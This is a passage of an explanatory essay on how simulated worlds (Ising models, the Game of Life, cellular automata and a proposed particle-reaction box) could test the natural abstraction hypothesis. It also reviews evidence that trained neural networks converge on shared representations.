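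The builder also chose the strength of the links. If they are too weak, noise erases everything over a distance, and if they are too strong, one giant pattern dominates the network. Wentworth set them at the boundary between these outcomes, reasoning that a system that abstracts well there should do so everywhere. As with the Ising temperature, this one number determines which kind of summary the system has.

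Wentworth (2023) gives a second example in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*. He placed 500 particles at random in a cube and 450 points in a second cube nearby, then calculated the gravitational potential at each point. He asked how many independent patterns of particle movement noticeably change the potential at those points. The particles have 1,500 coordinates, but a handful of patterns gave the result to within roughly 14%, and about 120 gave it to the limit of the computer's precision.

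The singular values fell in steps, and gravity probably explains why. From far away, the first summary of a cluster is its centre of mass, which takes 3 numbers. Its elongation takes 5 more, the next level of detail takes 7, and so on. The first ten groups have 3 + 5 + 7 + … + 21 = 120 numbers, which fits the pattern. The program's only rule was the formula for the potential, and it produced an ordered list of summaries that starts with the centre of mass, which physicists already use. Wentworth warns that this test, too, would fail in a chaotic system.

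### Gliders in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is further from physics but closer to everyday concepts, because it contains recognisable objects. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive and otherwise dies. The rule has no term for a glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

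*Finding gliders in the game of life*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, shows how observers could infer gliders without knowing the game's rule. In its example, scientists have two sensors on a diagonal, 25 cells apart, each reporting whether its cell is alive. With illustrative figures, each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They suppose that some object travels between the sensors and call it a glider, although they have never seen its shape.

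Their glider is not yet a good natural latent. The second sensor fires after only one in ten firings of the first, so the first sensor alone leaves about a third of the uncertainty about whether a glider made the trip. Sensors covering 5 by 5 cells could detect the glider's shape and direction of travel, and would come much closer to meeting the redundancy condition.

ARC aimed to detect gliders inside a model that predicts the sensors, which raises the question of which events should count. Two unrelated gliders might each set off one sensor, or a glider might crash into debris and a new one form nearby, heading the same way. ARC would exclude both cases but hopes to include a glider made by a "glider gun", a pattern that emits gliders regularly. But an explanation learned from random starting grids also includes how gliders usually form, so a detector based on it may reject one that formed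 in an unusual way. The correlation between the sensors shows that something travels between them, but it doesn't determine exactly which events the concept covers.

The objection that the builder planted the answer is weak for the Game of Life, because its inventor, the mathematician John Conway, did not write gliders into the rule. He did not pick the rule at random, though. Martin Gardner, who introduced the game to the public in 1970, reported that Conway had experimented for a long time to find a rule with unpredictable behaviour. Conway wanted some starting patterns that seemed to grow for ever, but none that could easily be proved to do so, and he wanted simple patterns that changed for a long time before settling down.

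A rule of this kind specifies whether a cell will be alive at the next step for each combination of its two possible current states and nine possible neighbour counts, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, such rules. Conway favoured rules with lively behaviour, and moving objects are more likely under those than under a rule that kills every cell at once. Gliders are therefore poor evidence that a typical rule has compact summaries, as typical physical systems would if abstractability held. Choosing a rule because it is interesting creates a milder form of the selection bias that comes from reporting only the best of many trained models.

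### What the builder still chooses

Even with no factor in the code, the builder makes choices that can settle the result, including which system to simulate and the shape of its grid. If the Ising spins stand in a single row instead of a grid, with the same rule and the same temperature of 2.0, the correlation between spins 20 sites apart is about 0.0000002. Ising found in the 1920s that such a row never magnetises above zero temperature. Spins on a triangular grid have six neighbours instead of four and a critical temperature of about 3.64, so at 3.0 they have an overall sign, while spins on a square grid do not.

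The second choice is the rule, including the numbers in it, such as the Ising temperature or the neighbour counts in Life.

Initial conditions matter in both systems. ARC's scientists start with 10% of cells alive at random. The chance that five particular cells are all alive is then 1 in 100,000, and counting the glider's four phases gives the post's figure of about 0.004% per cell. With 1% alive, the same estimate is 100,000 times smaller. With 90% alive, overcrowding leaves only about 4 cells in 10,000 alive after one step. The Ising grid has a similar problem if a simulation starts from random spins and cools suddenly to a temperature of 2.0. Patches of up and down spins then widen roughly with the square root of time, so two blocks 1,000 sites apart will not reliably share a sign until the program has updated every spin about a million times.

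The builder also chooses which variables anyone observes. If ARC's two sensors were in the same row instead of on a diagonal, no glider could set off both. The scientists would learn of other, rarer objects that travel along rows, and might never suspect that gliders exist.

The time span of the recording also matters. A glider needs 100 steps to travel between the sensors, so a 50-step recording cannot reveal it. In the Ising model, a long enough run can make the overall sign useless as a summary, because the sign can reverse. A grid whose edges wrap around must pass through a state with two boundaries right across it to reverse its sign. At T = 2.0, such states are about a hundred times less likely than uniform ones on a grid 10 spins wide, and about 10²⁰ times less likely on a grid 100 wide. The small grid therefore changes sign often, while the large one keeps its sign for longer than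 any simulation.

These choices differ from planting a factor because the builder often doesn't know what they will produce, and anyone can vary them to see whether the summary still holds. An Ising temperature of 1.9 or 2.1 would give the same sign as 2.0, so the result doesn't depend on that exact value. The planted factors in dSprites, a dataset of drawn shapes, can't be varied this way because changing them changes the answer key.

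### The rules are human abstractions too

A deeper objection is that people make the low-level rules. A reader commenting on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project update* objected that Wentworth was designing both the simulated environment and the thing that perceives it, in a mathematical language that people developed for their own use. Any human-like structures that emerged might therefore have come from Wentworth.

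In the Ising model, a spin stands for the magnetism of a whole atom. The physicists who devised the model had discarded the electrons, the vibrations of the crystal and, in most magnets, the fact that an atom's magnetism can point in any direction. A learner given a grid of up and down spins starts with a description that people had simplified until little but magnetisation was left to find. On this view, recovering the magnetisation shows only that one human abstraction follows from another.

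Wentworth replied that information at a distance is a property of the universe, like the conservation of energy. Aliens whose physics was very different from ours would make either equivalent predictions or wrong ones, at least outside the very small and very large scales where human physics is incomplete. Accurate predictions stay accurate in any notation, and energy is conserved even in parts of the universe that nobody will ever see.

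This answers the point about notation, but for a simulation the answer works only if the simulated rules predict the real system. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* states this condition for a gas, saying that a superintelligence will track the same conserved quantities as a human scientist if the billiard-ball picture is a good model of the gas. The rules of physics meet the condition because experimenters tested them and could have found them wrong.

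The Ising model has passed such tests in a limited area. Just below the critical temperature, the magnetisation of the two-dimensional model shrinks as (T_c − T)^(1/8). In some layered crystals, such as potassium cobalt fluoride, the magnetic atoms lie in nearly separate sheets and their spins point almost only up or down. Neutron measurements on these crystals in the 1970s gave exponents of about 0.12, close to the predicted 0.125. The three-dimensional model predicts the corresponding exponent for ordinary fluids near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, although a fluid has no spins. A 2020 Quanta Magazine article for the model's centenary describes its use for everything from magnets to brains.

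Physicists can also explain why so crude a model works. Near the critical temperature, many microscopic details, such as the shape of the grid, matter less and less as one looks at larger blocks. Systems that differ only in those details have the same exponents and belong to the same universality class. Someone who simplified those details differently in writing the Ising rule would therefore get the same exponents, though other things, including the critical temperature, would differ.

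This reply doesn't apply to the Game of Life, because its rule has never predicted any measurement. A learner that discovers gliders has found a feature of a world that a person selected. The reply also doesn't show that physical rules can stand in for the whole world. If physics is a patchwork of theories, as some philosophers argue, each rule is good evidence only within its own range of scales.

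### Recognising a known answer

An experimenter's prior knowledge could still bias the result. Everyone who trains a network on the Ising model knows about magnetisation and will look for it. One of the network's hundreds of internal variables probably resembles it, and an experimenter who finds that one may not ask what the others do. Wentworth's check for human-compatibility builds this bias into the method, because it tests whether a person recognises the summary.

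Freeborn argues that a learned variable belongs in a system's physics if its relationship to large-scale behaviour survives every change that is irrelevant according to an independent theory, whether or not anyone recognises the variable. Accurate prediction is not enough, because a program that tells wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background predicts well until someone photographs a husky in the snow. For the Ising model, the theory of universality specifies in advance which changes should not matter, and the exponent computed from the learned rule can be compared with the exact one. This check doesn't require knowing about majority rule.

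The check requires a theory that many systems lack. When a liquid cools fast enough, it becomes a glass, and its particles slow down enormously although their arrangement hardly changes. Cubuk and colleagues (2015) trained a classifier to predict from the positions of a particle's neighbours whether the particle was about to move. Its output, which they called softness, is a weighted sum of measurements of those positions. In later simulations, about 90% of the particles about to move had positive softness, and the energy barrier to movement changed steadily with softness.

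Softness is useful to anyone worried about planted answers because nobody wrote it into the simulation. It also has not been matched to density, stress or any other familiar quantity, so nobody can have found it by recognising a quantity they already knew. But no agreed theory of glass specifies which changes softness should survive. Freeborn concludes that softness cannot yet be certified, but that this is not evidence that it is a mere proxy.

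## What a simulated test would need in order to escape the objections

An experimenter can guard against most of the objections by planning the test differently. Seven requirements cover them:

1. The program's rules work at a lower level than the abstractions under test, so the code never names the summary. This meets the objection that a learner finds only what the builder put in.
2. The experimenter calculates the expected summary from mediation and redundancy before looking inside any learner. Nobody can then declare success because a variable looks familiar.
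3. The experimenter repeats the calculation for several partitions and several sets of sensors, in case one choice of variables decided the answer.
4. Some of the worlds have no natural latent except a constant. Learners that still seem to agree there are agreeing for another reason, such as a clue in the variances.
5. The learners differ in architecture, training method, memory and goals, so a shared design cannot explain their agreement.
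6. The program draws its rules, noise levels and gaps between scales from a broad family. This meets the objections that people pick interesting rules and that simulated worlds are too clean.
7. The experimenter writes down beforehand which result would count against the hypothesis. Without this, a defender can explain away any failure.

Calculating the summary in advance is hard. In *Background*, the post on the random network of 50,000 linked variables, Wentworth notes that the general problem is #P-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. An experimenter therefore needs worlds small or regular enough to solve.

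Drawing rules from a broad family is easier, and physicists have tried something like it. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, studied every rule for a row of black or white cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. For each rule, they grouped the cells into blocks and looked for a way to give each block a single colour so that the blocks' later colours could be predicted from their earlier colours alone.

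Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow the much simpler rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from their edges. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules, but some are trivial. Under rule 110, one five-cell pattern can never appear after the start, so a summary that records only whether each block has this pattern will record "no" for every block from then on.

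The other 16 rules may have coarse versions that nobody has found. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the search from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven. It found 56 new links between rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but had no proof that the list was complete. Many rules also have several coarse versions, which leaves the observer some choice. A coarse version also meets a weaker standard than a natural latent, because the details it drops may still help to predict the future.

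Even when worlds are drawn at random, the results depend on the family they are drawn from. Wentworth's network linked only variables that were close together on a plane. When he linked variables regardless of distance, the summaries grew from about 2–4 dimensions to 10 or 12, and two distant regions often needed different summaries. Wentworth considers such worlds a poor model of physical space, which seems right, but that reason for excluding them comes from outside the simulation.

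Sensors and learners can also change the result. In *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), networks that model human decisions matched human behaviour poorly when trained on symbolic inputs, but improved when the researchers retrained only their input connections on natural inputs. In *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), researchers trained image networks to recognise the shape and colour of drawn objects. On their measure, the networks represented these two planted factors more abstractly when they had more layers and when their initial random weights were smaller. Ten networks with the same depth and size of starting weights could therefore agree because of those settings.

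Comparisons between learners need a baseline too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a common similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), rises with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. By a rough calculation from their formula, two unrelated networks with 1,000 units each, compared on 1,001 inputs, would score about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

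Their remedy is to shuffle one network's inputs many times, so that they no longer match the other network's, and to count only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling usually gives. Researchers who report the best match among all pairs of layers must also take the best match in every shuffle.

### A complete design

The following test would meet all seven requirements on a small scale, but nobody appears to have run it. The world is a well-stirred box of 600 particles of four types, A, B, C and D. At each step the program picks two particles at random. If they match one side of a reaction on its list, it may replace them with the particles on the other side. Every reaction runs in both directions.

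Four types make ten possible pairs, and a reaction connects two of them, so there are 45 possible reactions. The program draws two. This gives 990 possible worlds, few enough to list in full. One of them has the reactions

A + A ⇄ B + C and B + B ⇄ A + D

To find what this world conserves, the experimenter looks for a weight for each type such that neither reaction changes the total weight. The weights must satisfy 2a = b + c and 2b = a + d. Setting c = 0 and a = 1 gives b = 2 and d = 3. The quantity

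E = (number of A) + 2 × (number of B) + 3 × (number of D)

therefore never changes. It behaves like an energy, though the program contains only the two reactions. Any other solution is a rescaled E plus a multiple of the number of particles, which is always 600.

The two parts of the system are the mixture at the start and the mixture much later. E can be computed exactly from either mixture, so the redundancy error is zero. Mediation holds if the reactions have had time to scramble everything else. Apart from E, the mixture can vary in two independent ways. If the correlation between start and finish has fallen to 0.01 in both, the mediation error is about 0.00014 bits.

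There are about 36 million possible starting mixtures. If the program picks one at random, a full description takes 25 bits, of which E accounts for about ten. E has 1,801 possible values and fits into 11 bits, so an experimenter who allows 12 bits of memory leaves room for E but not for a copy of the mixture.

Of the 990 worlds, 930 conserve exactly one weighted total. In 492 of these, the total is the number of one type that neither reaction changes, and in 138 it is the combined number of two types. The other 300 have a less obvious total like E, and they make the best test because no sensor displays the answer directly. Some lists of reactions also keep a count permanently odd or even. The experimenter can detect these worlds with the same algebra, done in whole numbers, and set them aside.

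The same program makes the control worlds by drawing three reactions instead of two. Of the 14,190 possible sets of three, 9,798 conserve no weighted total except the number of particles. Once the worlds with an odd-or-even rule are removed, the late mixture in the rest is almost independent of the starting mixture, so the ideal learner remembers nothing about the start.

The experimenter then varies what the learners can see. One set of sensors counts each of the four types, and another cannot tell A from B. The experimenter can also use a different partition and compare two scoops of 100 particles taken at the same late moment. If the four types are equally common, the average weight per particle in a scoop is 1.5, give or take 0.11, so the experimenter should expect only a rounded version of E to be close to natural. Adding sensor errors would test noisier worlds, and shortening the wait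 would test worlds where the scrambling is incomplete.

Two neural networks of different designs and a program that searches for formulas learn to predict the later mixture. Other learners are agents with different goals, such as choosing which of two starting mixtures will later contain more D, or more C. Each learner must pass its information about the starting mixture through the 12-bit memory.

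Before training, the experimenter records what would count as failure. For example, the hypothesis fails in this family if, in most of the 300 worlds, learners that do their own tasks nearly perfectly keep summaries that no simple formula can translate into one another. The experimenter also defines "simple" in advance. Checking only whether the good predictors recover E would be a weak test, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem already guarantees that they do.

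If the learners all keep E and little else, in forms that translate easily, the result supports convergence for worlds of this kind. The agents would provide the most informative evidence, because the theorem covers learners that predict the whole mixture, and an agent whose only goal is D does not have to predict all of it.

The predictors might instead represent E in forms that no simple formula connects. They would then have converged on the same information but not on the same concepts. If some predictors did badly while the formula search succeeded, the summary would exist but would be hard for those learners to find. Training them longer could show whether they were learning it slowly or would never learn it.

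Agents with different goals might each do well while keeping different summaries. If the tasks were demanding enough to reward general ability, this would count directly against Wentworth's view that agents with different goals can still converge. Choosing between two mixtures may be too easy, so the experimenter should also include agents that learn their goal only after storing information about the start.

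Agreement between learners in the control worlds would invalidate the test. Those worlds contain nothing to converge on, so the agreement would have to come from the learners' design, the scoring or the comparison method, which might also explain any agreement in the other worlds.

### Comparing the designs

The table lists which objections each kind of test escapes. "Known answer" means that the experimenter can check the learner against something.

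| Design | Planted answer | Choice of variables | Too clean | Hand-picked world | Invented world | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted factors | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Real apparatus with chosen inputs | partly | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Physical simulation | yes | partly | partly | no | partly | sometimes |
| Randomly drawn rules | yes | partly | partly | partly | no | in small worlds |
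| Networks trained on real data | yes | no | yes | partly | yes | rarely |

The light tunnel only partly escapes the objection that people planted the abstractions, because real light made the pictures but people chose the five controls. Physical simulations such as the Ising model can use measured noise and scales, and simulations with random rules can cover a range of both. Either design lets the experimenter test many partitions, but only those they think of trying. With random rules, nobody picks the particular world, but somebody still chooses the family of rules it comes from.

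No row escapes everything. The designs with the clearest answers are mostly the furthest from the world that the hypothesis describes.

### The step from a simulation to our universe

Abstractability is a claim about most physical systems in our universe. A simulation can show that compact summaries arise under given rules, but not that our world follows rules of that kind.

In the box of particles, every world with two reactions conserves some weighted total besides the number of particles, because two equations leave at least two of the four weights free. With three reactions, 31% of worlds conserve such a total, and with four, about 10% do. An experimenter could therefore report that compact summaries are universal or that they are rare, depending only on the number of reactions chosen.

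Israeli and Goldenfeld's rows of cells give a larger contrast. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules have a coarse version. Each block has four possible states, so the blocks form a four-state world. When Israeli and Goldenfeld drew rules for four-state worlds completely at random, only about one in 16 million had a coarse version. They argue that local rules become simple at large scales, and that almost all of them have a coarse version if the blocks are big enough. They support this with numerical experiments rather than a proof, and even a proof would cover only worlds made of cells.

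Using tested physical laws brings a simulation closer to nature, but even a faithful simulation of one liquid is little evidence about cells, forests or economies. To support a claim about "most" systems, someone would have to decide which systems to count and how heavily to weight each. Sampling from an invented family with a random number generator settles both choices for that family, but nobody has a list of natural systems and their weights.

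This problem affects the convergence claim less, because a simulation can supply the natural latents that the claim presupposes. The doubtful step for that claim is generalizing from the learners in the test to other minds.

### Starting from networks trained on real data

Wentworth proposes training networks on recordings of real physical systems. *The Plan* calls this approach "mind-first" because it starts with what the networks have in common and works back to the structure of the world. Natural latents came instead from the "territory-first" study of physical systems, which was Wentworth's main focus for several years.

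The mind-first approach would ideally find out how networks store a pattern before anyone knows which pattern it is. For example, if researchers established that networks always store a repeating quantity as a ring, then a ring inside a network trained on unfamiliar data would show that something in the data repeats. There are hints of such regularities. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 article by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, reports that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as loops, and the years of history as smooth curves.

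*The Plan* says that the tools so far, including natural latents, do not explain how networks represent structure in general. A commenter added that networks learn in small steps, each of which has to reduce the error a little, so they may never find a solution whose parts are useless until all are in place. Two networks could therefore agree because the same training method steers both towards solutions it can reach in stages.

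The main evidence that trained networks agree comes from work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. When Gröger and colleagues applied a shuffling correction, most of the convergence in overall similarity disappeared, but different networks still tended to place the same items near one another. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that the distances between even nearby items do not match across networks.

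That finding is real and fits the natural abstraction hypothesis reasonably well, since a concept such as "dog" depends more on which animals belong together than on the exact distances between them. But some of the agreement has more ordinary causes. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 for similarity and trained ones only 0.612. The paper attributes what remains after training to shared architecture and shared data. Both figures are raw CKA scores, which chance may inflate, but the comparison still shows that a high score can mislead without an untrained baseline.

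*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models that read text from left to right resembled one another more than they resembled a model that reads in both directions. A neighbour-based measure did not separate the two kinds of model. The paper covers few models and leaves open whether the similarity comes from the world or from training data.

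A deeper difficulty is that the data are mostly human records. People took the photographs, chose their subjects, and wrote the captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the claim that networks converge on one underlying reality from the more modest claim that they converge on the structure that generates their observations. The evidence may support the modest claim, but for a collection of photographs, that structure includes the photographers. If two networks both form the concept "birthday cake", the reason may be that people care about birthdays.

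This approach also has no known correct answer to check results against. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says that researchers disagree about what the networks converge to. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that most recent methods for extracting concepts assume that a hidden process generated the data and that learning reverses it. This assumption is true by construction in a toy world, but it is part of what needs testing in the real one.

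Checking candidates against mediation and redundancy is of limited help, because too many variables may pass. Adragna notes on the forum LessWrong that any data set may contain a huge number of natural latents. Whatever all dogs share is one candidate, but every smaller group of dogs also shares something, and even ten dogs make 1,013 groups of two or more. The hypothesis must explain why minds would use "dog" and perhaps "poodle" but not most of the others. Limited memory is a plausible explanation, and it is easier to test in a toy world than with a collection of photographs.

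For some real data, part of the right answer is already known. Goodfire reports that a model trained on genomes contains the tree of life, the branching pattern of descent that connects all species. Biologists had worked out much of that tree from fossils and anatomy, so they can check the model against evidence it was not trained on. People did not write the genomes, though they chose which ones to sequence. A species' position on the tree is also a good candidate for a natural latent, because different parts of a genome carry traces of the same ancestry. Researchers could test this redundancy by estimating the position separately from two halves of each genome.

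Goodfire also describes a previously unknown class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease, which appeared as a curve inside a model trained on chemical marks that regulate genes. Nobody could have planted these markers or recognised them from experience, so they avoid the worry that researchers find only familiar concepts. For the same reason, researchers can check them only by going back to patients and measuring.
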